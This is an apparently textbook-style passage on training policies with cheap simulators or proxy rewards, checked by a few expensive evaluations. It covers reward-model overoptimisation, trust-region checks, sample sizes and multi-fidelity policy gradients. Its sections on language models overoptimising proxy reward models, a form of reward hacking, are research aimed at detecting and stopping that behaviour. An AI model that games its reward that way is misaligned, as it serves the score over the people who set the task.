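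*See it to Place it* (2026) defends wirelength as the standard objective, arguing that it directly affects the physical causes of final chip quality. Final timing also depends on the tools that run after placement, so it is a noisy measure of the placement. Wang and colleagues' data partly support this view. HPWL calculated over all cells closely tracked routed wirelength, but HPWL calculated over the macros alone, which many learned placers optimise, tracked it only weakly. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) reports that a placer which never optimises wirelength produced shorter routed wires than ChiPFormer, a reinforcement-learning placer, on seven of eight designs, by up to 25.1%. It explains that positions with the lowest estimated wirelength can force the real wires to take detours.

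A poor chip can also result from a poor search. Google's placement agent, AlphaChip, receives a proxy reward based on wirelength, density and congestion. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, since revised) found in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that human experts and simulated annealing, a much older search method, did better with substantially less computation. Google researchers had criticised an earlier version for omitting pre-training and using too little computing power, and the revision adds pre-training and more computing power. Simulated annealing optimised the same proxy as AlphaChip, so a better reward can't explain its advantage on that proxy.

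### Separating reward error from dynamics error

In molecule design and chip placement, the whole gap between J(π) and Ĵ(π) comes from the reward. When the dynamics are approximate too, a disappointing result in the accurate simulator doesn't show whether to fix the reward or the dynamics. One batch of runs in the accurate simulator can separate the two errors if it records every state and action.

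The first step is to run the frozen policy in the expensive simulator and calculate its true return. The second is to apply the cheap reward r̂ to the same recorded states and actions, with the same discounting. This gives a rescored return, J_r̂(π), which combines accurate dynamics with the cheap reward. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\underbrace{\big[J(\pi)-J_{\hat r}(\pi)\big]}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\big[J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]}_{\text{dynamics error}}$$

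Suppose the policy's average return is 90 in the cheap simulator and 40 in the expensive one, and rescoring the expensive trajectories with r̂ gives 70. The reward error is 40 − 70 = −30, and the dynamics error is 70 − 90 = −20, so the reward accounts for 30 of the 50 points by which the cheap simulator overestimates the return. Refitting r̂ would be the better first repair, and the batch already contains the true rewards needed to do it.

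The estimate of the reward error is usually more precise than that of the dynamics error, because it compares two returns from the same trajectories and much of the random variation cancels out. Suppose the true and rescored returns each have a standard deviation of 20 points across episodes, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 5. With the 86 episodes in the illustrative budget, the standard error is about 0.5 points for the reward error. It is about 2.2 points for the dynamics error, provided there are enough low-fidelity rollouts to make their noise negligible.

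The split depends on whether the reward or the dynamics is changed first. One could instead keep the cheap trajectories and score them with the true reward. If that gave 75, the reward error would be 75 − 90 = −15 and the dynamics error 40 − 75 = −35. The total is still −50, but the dynamics error is now the larger part. Both splits are correct. They differ because the cheap reward is off by 30 points on the states the policy visits in the expensive simulator, but by only 15 on those it visits in the cheap one. Rescoring the expensive trajectories is usually more useful, because it measures the reward's error on the states the policy will actually visit. It also needs no further evaluations of the true reward.

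Errors can also cancel. If the true return is 60, the rescored return 90 and the cheap return 60, the cheap simulator's estimate is correct even though it combines a reward error of −30 with a dynamics error of +30. Comparing only the totals would reveal neither error. If an engineer then corrected the reward, the cheap return would rise to 90 and the estimate would get worse. Reward errors can also cancel across episodes if r̂ is too generous in some and too harsh in others, so it is worth looking at individual episodes as well as the average.

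All of this requires r̂ to be computable on the expensive simulator's states. That is easy when r̂ is a formula of quantities both simulators output, such as the waiting times in the call-centre study. It is harder when r̂ takes a world model's internal code as input, like the 64 numbers that summarised each VizDoom frame. The expensive simulator's states must then pass through the same encoder, and any encoding mistake counts as reward error. If the two simulators use different time steps, the recorded trajectory must also be converted to the time step r̂ was designed for. Any uncertainty penalty added for training should be left out of r̂, because it deliberately makes the reward an underestimate and would show up as reward error.

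## How can a few expensive runs check a policy?

Rescoring a batch of expensive runs shows where a simulator's error comes from. By then, however, the team may have spent its whole training run on a bad policy. Interrupting the cheap training now and then to run the current policy in the expensive simulator can catch the problem earlier. One round of this works as follows:

1. Save the current policy, π_old, train it in the cheap simulator for a limited number of updates, and freeze the result as π_new.
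2. Run both policies in the expensive simulator from the same starting states.
3. Compare the gain the cheap simulator predicted, Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_old), with the actual gain, J(π_new) − J(π_old).
4. Continue from π_new, stop, roll back to π_old, or refit the cheap simulator.

The third step compares gains because a cheap simulator can overestimate every policy and still show which changes help. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five robot policies on the same 45 table layouts in simulation and in reality. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, but the policies ranked in the same order in both.

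A failed check leaves several options. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an AI agent writes a robot's control program, tries changes in simulation and then tests them on the robot. If the robot behaves differently than in simulation in a way that affects the decision, the agent can revise the simulator, simulate a different part of the task, ask for a demonstration, or continue with the robot alone.

### The ratio of actual to predicted gain

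Engineers who optimise designs with approximate models have a rule for deciding how far to go between checks. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, published in 1998, adapted it from classical optimisation. Written for returns, it uses the ratio

$$r=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})}{\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat J(\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

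If the cheap simulator predicts a gain of 20 points and the policy really gains 12, then r = 0.6. The ratio determines how far the next round may move from the current policy. This limit is the radius of the trust region, the neighbourhood in which the cheap simulator is assumed to be reliable. With the typical thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75, the rule is:

| Ratio r | Policy to keep | Limit for the next round |
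|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | New | Longer |
| 0.10 to 0.75 | New | Unchanged |
| Above 0 but below 0.10 | New | Shorter |
| 0 or below | Old | Shorter |

For a policy, the limit could be a number of training updates or a maximum change in its action probabilities. A ratio well above 1 also means the cheap simulator's prediction was wrong, but the limit still grows because all that matters is whether training in the cheap simulator leads to real improvement. The ratio is meaningless when the predicted gain is close to zero.

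Alexandrov and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this procedure converges to a point where no small change improves the accurate objective. At the start of each round, the approximate model must match the accurate one in value and gradient. A short enough step will then always help, so shrinking the limit on step size eventually produces an improvement.

A cheap simulator for reinforcement learning rarely meets the gradient condition. Adding a constant to Ĵ makes the values match, but matching the gradients requires an estimate of ∇J, which takes many rollouts in the accurate simulator. Without that estimate, ∇Ĵ may point more than 90 degrees away from ∇J, and then even a tiny step along ∇Ĵ lowers the true return. If checks keep failing as the rounds get shorter, the simulator probably needs refitting. Alexandrov and colleagues also suggest using the ratio to choose between models,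 switching to a more accurate one after poor predictions and perhaps to a cheaper one after very good ones.

The engineering rule also assumes that the accurate objective can be computed exactly, but returns are noisy. Suppose the predicted gain is 10 points, returns have a standard deviation of 20, and each policy gets 43 of the 86 expensive episodes in the illustrative budget. The standard error of r is then about 0.43, so a policy with a true r of 0.75 could easily have a measured r of 0.10. Running both policies with the same starting states and random noise would reduce the standard error to 0.14 if their returns had a correlation of 0.9. Waiting until the predicted gain is larger also reduces it, but risks training for longer in the wrong direction.

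### Stopping before the true score falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model policy can be optimised against a proxy before more training does harm. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the expensive evaluator, and its comparisons of pairs of answers were used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the larger model's score, which they call the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

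They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far each had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_init) over answers drawn from the new policy π. With d as the square root of this divergence and the starting score set to zero, the gold scores followed these curves:

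$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The curves also show how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong distance. A reinforcement-learning policy that stops at half the peak distance keeps about 85% of the best possible gain, and one that stops 20% short of the peak or 20% past it keeps about 98%. At twice the peak distance it keeps 61%, and at 2.7 times it is no better than the starting policy. Best-of-n loses its gain sooner, with none left at twice the peak distance. A team therefore doesn't need to find the exact peak, but it needs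 to avoid going far past it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold at the start, where its slope is infinite. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Penalizing KL divergence made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given distance, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

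Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation takes the policy outside the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, as in the earlier example of 1,000 policies, a longer search still raises the winner's expected true score.

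### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also appears in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's judgements as the reference, found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits their results well. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall pattern.

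Not every proxy produces that pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation against the proxy increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case with no fall, where the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Stopping at the first decline would be a mistake in the fall-then-rise case, which is a reason to save old policies and sometimes train a little further before giving up.

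Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for how the safe distance depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Once K passes log M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks overoptimising the proxy. Ten times as much data therefore allows only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. Over that 500-fold increase, √log M grows by only 40%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the preference labels had no noise, but for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well.

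Refitting the proxy between rounds should let the policy go further. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh proxy in each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, k rounds that each stopped at their own peak would give k times the gain of one round.

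In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of refitting the proxy and retraining the policy. Overoptimisation fell as the proxy improved, but with most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each proxy on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable, whereas policies that built on the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. So if a check finds serious overoptimisation, refitting the proxy may not be enough, and the policy should probably be rolled back too.

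A team can also use a cautious rule to decide when to stop training without any expensive runs. The method in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes a limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true one, and stops training as soon as going further would lower the reward under at least one function within that angle. This prevented the true reward from falling in every case tested but gave up 10% to 44% of it on average, because it was often still rising when training stopped. Checking the policy with expensive runs can avoid some of that loss.

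### How often to check

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions got worse early in training:

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 |

The drop of five answers by step 30 could easily be chance. The drop of 14 by step 45, when less than a tenth of the training was over, is harder to attribute to chance. Training continued to the end, and on a separate count of 320 questions the final model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly and improved on only four.

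*EvalStop* (2026) estimates how much computation frequent checks save on a computing cluster that runs many training jobs. In its simulated workloads, checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation by stopping overoptimised jobs, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. The training loss couldn't replace these checks because it fell in both healthy and overoptimised jobs. When each evaluation takes hours, the checks could use more computation than they save, so these results don't establish how often to check in that case.

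### How many runs does a check need?

Suppose the cheap simulator predicts an average return of 90. The team wants to know whether the true average is lower by 10 points or more, and returns in the expensive simulator have a standard deviation of σ = 20. Cheap runs are plentiful, so their average is known almost exactly. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size Δ = 10 (80% power). If the average return is approximately normally distributed, the number of expensive runs needed is

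$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.8\times 20}{10}\right)^2\approx 31.4$$

which rounds up to 32. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Halving the gap to 5 points would quadruple the number of runs to 126.

Coupled rollouts can reduce the number of expensive runs needed. The team pairs each expensive run with a cheap run that has the same starting state and random noise, then measures the difference between their returns. If both returns have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1−ρ). With σ = 20 and ρ = 0.9, this is 80, compared with 400 for the expensive return alone, and the number of expensive runs needed falls to 7 (6.3 rounded up). If ρ is below 0.5, subtracting the cheap return adds more noise than it removes, so comparing the expensive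 average with the known cheap average is more precise.

For small samples, the normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed, because the standard deviation also has to be estimated. A t-test, which allows for this, needs about 34 runs instead of 32, and 9 instead of 7. Seven or nine runs are also unlikely to include a rare failure. If a policy crashes in 5% of episodes, there is a 63% chance that nine runs will include no crashes.

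Comparing two policies takes more runs than evaluating one, since both averages are uncertain. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 63 independent runs of each policy, more than the illustrative budget allows. In *SO-101 Bench*, the best system succeeded on 29 of 45 real layouts and the next best on 24. Their results differed on 15 layouts, with the best system succeeding on 10 and the other on 5. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would still arise about 30% of the time. This problem is common in robotics, where evaluations often have just 10 to 60 trials (*Beyond Binary Success*, 2026).

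These numbers limit how quickly a check can detect overoptimisation. Suppose the true return follows Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve and peaks 20 points above its starting value. With 86 independent runs of each policy, a check can reliably tell the peak policy from a later one only when their true returns differ by at least about 8.5 points. The return doesn't fall that far until the policy is slightly more than twice as far from its starting point as it was at the peak. So stopping when the predicted gains no longer appear in the expensive simulator is better than waiting for a statistically clear decline.

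### Correcting many cheap runs with a few expensive ones

A team may also want to know how good a policy is, with a reliable margin of error. Prediction-powered inference estimates this by averaging many cheap runs and correcting the average with a few paired ones. Let f be a cheap score and Y the expensive score for the same situation. With N cheap runs and n further pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f_i\big)$$

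Suppose a policy averages 90 over 1,000 cheap runs, and in 20 paired runs it averages 78 in the expensive simulator and 88 in the cheap one. The correction is 78 − 88 = −10, so the estimate of the policy's expensive score is 90 − 10 = 80. This estimate is right on average even if the cheap simulator is biased, because the correction removes the bias on average. If f is the cheap score, Y is the expensive score, and there are N cheap runs and n paired runs, the variance of the estimate is Var(f)/N + Var(Y−f)/n. More cheap runs shrink only the first term, so the estimate has lower variance than a plain average of n expensive runs only if Y−f varies less than Y.

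Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them in a plate or box. They call their method SureSim. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photo. About 2,100 other objects existed only in simulation. To make the paired scores agree more closely, they gave the policy the same random seed in both the real and simulated tests and averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly shifted starting positions.

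| Policy tested | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Real evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easy positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Each row uses 60 paired evaluations. For the first policy, an evaluation is the average of five real trials with one object, so the 60 evaluations took 300 real trials. The method narrowed that policy's 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. In the last row, the robot succeeded almost every time and the simulation couldn't predict its few failures, so the simulated scores only added noise.

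Judging by the variances, unlimited simulation could save up to 48% of the real evaluations in the first row and 35% in the second. Badithela and colleagues saved less, probably because their intervals are guaranteed to be valid even in small samples, which makes them wider. *Sim2Val* (2025) combines real and simulated results with a control variate and can learn a function that makes the simulated scores more predictive. But Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from this kind of method could contain the true average less often than claimed, especially with more simulated runs.

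The correction is valid only if the paired and extra situations come from the same distribution. In the second experiment, the general policy's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. Its real score was 0.825, so the formula above gives 0.772 + 0.005 = 0.777. If the extra objects are harder than the paired ones, that estimate is almost 5 percentage points too low, and more simulation wouldn't help. A team can avoid this problem by drawing every starting state from one list and choosing at random which ones to also run in the expensive simulator.

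The number of extra simulator runs also matters. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) compared SureSim with its own method using 30 pairs and only 20 extra simulator runs. It acknowledges that 20 may be too few for SureSim. SureSim beat a plain average when it had 3,200 extra runs.

### When the check becomes a target

All these calculations assume that the expensive runs weren't used to choose the policy. Suppose a team saves ten policies during training, runs each one 8 times in the expensive simulator and keeps the one with the highest average. If all ten are equally good and returns have a standard deviation of 20, each average has a standard error of 7.1. The highest of the ten averages will be about 11 points too high, for the same reason as the winner's among the 1,000 policies.

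The same thing happens when a team uses expensive runs to choose a learning rate, decide when to stop, or accept a training round. Suppose the old policy's value is known exactly, and an equally good new policy gets 86 fresh runs. Half the time, the new policy will look better and the team will accept it with an estimated value that is, on average, 1.7 points too high. If that estimate becomes the next round's baseline, a real improvement may look like a decline. The team can avoid this by rerunning the old policy from new starting states at each check.

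Reusing one fixed set of starting states also favours policies that happen to do well on those states, so with each round of selection the score becomes a proxy reward. Gao and colleagues describe ordinary overfitting in the same terms, as optimising a score on a finite sample when the real goal is to do well in general.

This bias depends on how much information the checks reveal. Twenty checks that each return only "pass" or "fail" have about a million possible sequences of results. The highest of j normally distributed estimates is on average at most √(2 log j) standard errors above the truth, or about 5.3 for a million estimates. With a fixed set of 86 runs, the final policy's score could therefore be up to 11 points too high on average, though the bias would usually be much smaller. Exact scores reveal more than pass or fail, so they allow more overfitting.

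Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a policy is fine throughout and a team tests it ten times at 5% significance, using fresh runs each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing at 0.5% each time keeps the overall chance below 5% but increases the number of runs per check from 32 to 54.

Fresh runs for each check prevent overfitting to particular starting states, but picking the best of several results still inflates the winner's score. To avoid this, a team can set some runs aside and use them once, after every choice is final. With 86 episodes, it could give ten candidates 4 runs each and keep 46 for the winner. The first stage would have a standard error of 10 points per candidate, so it could only rule out clearly bad policies. The final estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points and no selection bias, provided that the team doesn't switch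 to another candidate if the result is disappointing.

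## How can cheap and expensive runs be combined during training?

Expensive episodes that aren't reserved for the final test can help train the policy. Policy gradient updates computed from those episodes alone are correct on average, but very noisy when each update uses only a few episodes. Updates from the cheap simulator have little noise but follow the wrong gradient. A control variate combines the two, so that the expensive runs set the average direction of each update and the cheap runs remove some of its noise.

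### How a control variate works

Suppose a policy averages 60 over four expensive episodes. In the cheap simulator, it averages 95 from the same four starting states and 90 over thousands of other episodes. The four starting states were therefore probably easier than usual, by about 5 points in the cheap simulator. If the expensive return typically rises by 0.8 points for each extra point in the cheap simulator, the easier states added about 4 points to the expensive average, so 56 is a better estimate of the policy's value.

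The cheap simulator overrates this policy by more than 30 points, but that bias cancels, as it does in prediction-powered inference.

In general, let X be the return of an expensive run, Y the return of the cheap run coupled to it, and μ_Y the average cheap return. The corrected return is

$$Z=X+c\,(Y-\mu_Y)$$

with c = −0.8 in the example. Because Y − μ_Y averages zero, Z has the same average as X for any fixed c. Its variance is

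$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)+c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

This is a quadratic in c. With ρ as the correlation between X and Y, and σ_X and σ_Y as their standard deviations, the minimum is at

$$c^*=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=-\rho\,\frac{\sigma_X}{\sigma_Y}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Z)=(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

The benefit grows slowly at first and then very quickly:

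| Correlation ρ | Share of variance left | Four expensive runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 97% | 4.1 runs |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.3 runs |
| 0.6 | 64% | 6.3 runs |
| 0.9 | 19% | 21 runs |
| 0.99 | 2% | 201 runs |

The coupled tests of a finished policy subtract the whole cheap return, which sets c = −1. That subtraction no longer helps when the correlation falls to 0.5, but the best c still removes a quarter of the variance there. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one of the same size, because the reduction in variance depends only on ρ².

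In practice the cheap average is also an estimate. With n expensive runs and N separate cheap ones, the variance of the corrected average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{N}\right]$$

At a correlation of 0.9, with 100 separate cheap runs for each expensive one, the second term adds only about 4% to the variance.

### The multi-fidelity policy gradient

Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, applied this idea to training. Their method, the multi-fidelity policy gradient (MFPG), builds on REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy gradient algorithms. REINFORCE gives each run of T steps a score:

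$$X=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}G_t\,\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

G_t is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the run. The algorithm holds G_t fixed and follows the gradient of X with respect to the policy's weights. This makes an action more likely when a high G_t followed it. The average of these gradients over many runs estimates the gradient of the policy's value.

Each MFPG update has four steps:

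1. Run the current policy in the expensive simulator, recording the starting state of each run and the random numbers used to choose its actions.
2. Start a cheap run from each recorded state and reuse the same random numbers.
3. Run a much larger, independent batch in the cheap simulator.
4. Score every run and update the policy with the corrected gradient.

With X_i and Y_i as the scores of the i-th coupled pair, and Ȳ as the average score of the large cheap batch, the corrected gradient is

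$$\nabla J\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\big[X_i+c\,(Y_i-\bar Y)\big]$$

MFPG reuses the random numbers by having the policy network output a mean and a standard deviation for each action. The action is then the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, so a draw of +1 puts the action one standard deviation above the mean in both simulators. The two actions may still differ, because the simulators gradually reach different states. Any randomness inside the simulators remains independent, since users often can't control it.

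The update includes the cheap simulator's gradient twice with opposite signs, estimated once from the coupled runs and once from the large batch. Both groups of cheap runs use the same policy and draw their starting states from the same distribution, so their gradients have the same average and cancel on average, even if the cheap simulator's dynamics and rewards are wrong. A poor cheap simulator can therefore leave the update noisy, but it doesn't bias it.

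MFPG relies more on the cheap simulator when the paired scores are more strongly correlated. If the cheap simulator is perfect and has no randomness of its own, the two runs in each pair are identical and c is −1. The paired scores then cancel, and the update comes entirely from the large cheap batch. With no correlation, c is zero and only the expensive runs contribute to the update.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, training converges to a policy where the gradient of the expensive return is zero, however inaccurate the cheap simulator is. They also prove that a higher correlation gives a tighter bound on the gradient after a given number of updates. The proofs treat c as known, but the practical algorithm estimates it from running averages that include the current runs, which can introduce a small bias.

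The proof of the faster rate has a more serious gap. It applies the factor 1−ρ², which describes the variance of the score, to the variance of the score's gradient. Two scores can agree perfectly at the current weights while their gradients are unrelated, and the correction then adds noise to the update. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a speed-up than the formula is.

### Harmful data and a reversed reward

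Liu and colleagues tested MFPG on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. The cheap simulator had normal physics, and the "expensive" one multiplied gravity or friction by a factor between 0.5 and 5. Each update used 100 expensive steps and up to 100 times as many cheap ones. The main comparisons had 20 training runs per setting.

For the hopper and the walker, the cheap data either helped or did no harm. MFPG was the only method that significantly beat REINFORCE trained on the expensive data alone in all eight settings with factors from 0.5 to 2. At a factor of 5, the correlation dropped sharply and the benefit disappeared.

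The cheetah was a harder test because its cheap data was harmful. At factors from 0.5 to 2, policies trained only in the cheap simulator did significantly worse than policies trained on the scarce expensive data. MFPG did about as well as expensive data alone, so it gained nothing from the cheap simulator but wasn't harmed by it. At five times the normal friction, it matched expensive data alone at first, then became unstable and finished with a lower return. Liu and colleagues suspect noise in the estimate of c, and high variance can make even an unbiased update a bad one.

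Another 24 settings, with only five runs each, brought the total to 39. MFPG's median final return fell below half of the expensive-only median in two of the 39 settings, while the median from training on cheap data alone fell below that threshold in 13.

In one test, the hopper's cheap simulator gave the negative of the true reward. A policy trained only there learned to end each episode as quickly as possible, and REINFORCE made limited progress using only the small amount of expensive data. MFPG did substantially better than either. The scores from the two simulators were negatively correlated, so c became positive and MFPG used the cheap simulator's signal with its sign reversed. A wrong reward therefore needn't ruin the update, but this one was useful because a reversed reward contains all the information in the true one. A proxy unrelated to the true reward would provide little or no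 correlation to exploit.

Reusing the random numbers clearly sped up learning on the hopper with 1.2 times the normal friction. It helped much less at half the normal friction, because the different dynamics soon made the paired runs diverge anyway. The benefit also shrank as the amount of expensive data increased. It was large with 100 or 200 expensive steps per update and mostly gone above 500.

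MFPG requires a cheap simulator that can start from any chosen state. Liu and colleagues left out a fourth robot, a simulated ant, because they couldn't reliably reset its contact forces. The two simulators in each of their pairs differ only in a physical constant. A steady-state wake model and a time-varying one differ in structure, so the correlation between them could be much lower.

### What changes with PPO

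Engineers more often train robots with PPO, which reuses each batch for several updates and typically collects short pieces of episodes from thousands of parallel simulators. In tests with a walking humanoid, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that replacing REINFORCE with PPO without other changes gave the lowest training return of all the variants they compared. Without safeguards, the correction increased the variance in most training iterations, sometimes more than 1,000-fold.

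One cause is that paired runs drift apart. After a few seconds, one humanoid may have fallen while the other is still walking, and their scores are then only weakly related. The new method, MFPG-PPO, therefore periodically resets the cheap run to the expensive run's current state (every 24 steps in the locomotion tasks). If one run ends early, the method ignores the other's steps until the next reset.

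PPO also uses a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state, and treats an action as good only if it led to a higher return than predicted. MFPG-PPO trains three critics, one each for the expensive runs, the coupled cheap runs and the large batch of cheap runs, because each group visits different states. Using fewer critics made little difference with 512 parallel expensive simulators but lowered returns with 128.

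The last safeguard turns the correction off when it is unreliable. In simulation, the method re-estimates c for every small batch and requires a 90% confidence interval that excludes zero. The corrected scores must also vary less than the uncorrected ones. If either check fails, the method sets c to zero and PPO updates the policy from the expensive data alone. Removing either the checks or the frequent re-estimation of c lowered returns moderately at most, but removing both made learning collapse with 512 expensive simulators.

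Re-synchronising biases the update, because the correction no longer averages exactly zero. The coupled cheap runs restart from states that the policy reached in the expensive simulator, while the large batch continues from states reached in the cheap one, so their average scores can differ. If the coupled runs average 5 and the large batch averages 3, then with c = −0.8 the correction averages −0.8 × (5 − 3) = −1.6.

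Restarting the large batch from the recorded expensive states would remove the bias. But both groups of cheap runs would then share the same few starting points, so comparing them couldn't show whether those points were unusually favorable. If 60% of the variance came from which states the expensive runs reached, at least 60% would remain, even with a perfect cheap simulator. Liu and colleagues accept some bias so that the correction can also reduce this part of the variance. Because of this bias, the earlier convergence proof doesn't cover MFPG-PPO.

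This bias can matter in practice. Liu and colleagues tried periodic resets on the hopper in the first MFPG paper. The resets sped up learning when friction was 1.2 times normal, but when friction was half of normal, they lowered returns in the second half of training. The main method therefore left them out.

### Matching 16 times as much expensive data

Liu and colleagues tested MFPG-PPO on a humanoid and a four-legged robot, each on flat and rough ground. Their cheap simulator used simpler collision shapes and longer physics time steps, and it let the robot's limbs pass through each other. The usual setup runs 4,096 simulators in parallel. Liu and colleagues ran 4,096 cheap simulators and only 8 to 512 expensive ones, starting from a policy briefly trained in the cheap simulator.

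The humanoid on rough ground was the hardest task. PPO trained only on expensive data ended with a return near zero when it had 32 or fewer expensive simulators. With 8, 16 and 32 expensive simulators, MFPG-PPO matched or exceeded the average return of PPO trained with 16 times as many. Across all four tasks, with 64 to 512 expensive simulators, MFPG-PPO beat PPO trained on the same expensive data in 14 of 16 settings. In the other two, both on flat ground, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

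The 16-fold figure counts only expensive data. MFPG-PPO ran 4,104 cheap simulators alongside its 8 expensive ones. It therefore used less total computation than PPO with 128 expensive simulators only if an expensive step required more than about 34 times the computation of a cheap one.

A simpler alternative is to train at length in the cheap simulator and then fine-tune on expensive data. Liu and colleagues tested this on the same humanoid task, starting both MFPG-PPO and PPO on expensive data alone from a policy trained for 8,000 iterations in the cheap simulator. MFPG-PPO finished with the higher average return at each of the five smallest budgets. PPO on expensive data alone still collapsed at the two smallest, so long pretraining didn't remove the problem of noisy updates.

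A second version of MFPG-PPO divides a fixed budget between the two simulators. If an expensive run costs w_h and a cheap one w_l, the number of cheap runs per expensive run that minimises the variance, in an idealised model, is

$$\nu^*=\max\left\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{w_h}{w_l}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}$$

With a cost ratio of 10, this gives about 6.5 cheap runs per expensive run at a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.3, it gives only the one cheap run coupled to each expensive run, and the method falls back to expensive data alone. This version beat PPO in all 16 settings, but the comparison favours it. In the smallest setting, its budget per iteration was enough for 64 expensive rollouts and 4,096 cheap ones. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula would allocate about 286 expensive rollouts from that budget, while PPO had 64.

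### Four real episodes per update

On a physical Franka robot arm, the expensive runs were attempts to pick up a cube and lift it to a target. A side-mounted camera located the cube but had no valid view of it in about 69% of the training steps, whereas the cube's position was always available in simulation. The starting policy almost always succeeded in simulation but only 40% of the time on the real arm. Liu and colleagues then ran 80 updates, each with four real episodes, and repeated the experiment three times.

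MFPG-PPO reached an average success rate of 91.7%, compared with 55.0% for PPO trained only on the real episodes. The worst MFPG-PPO training run reached 90%, and the best PPO run reached 70%. As the policy improved on the real arm, its success rate in simulation fell, which suggests that the policy was adapting to the hardware.

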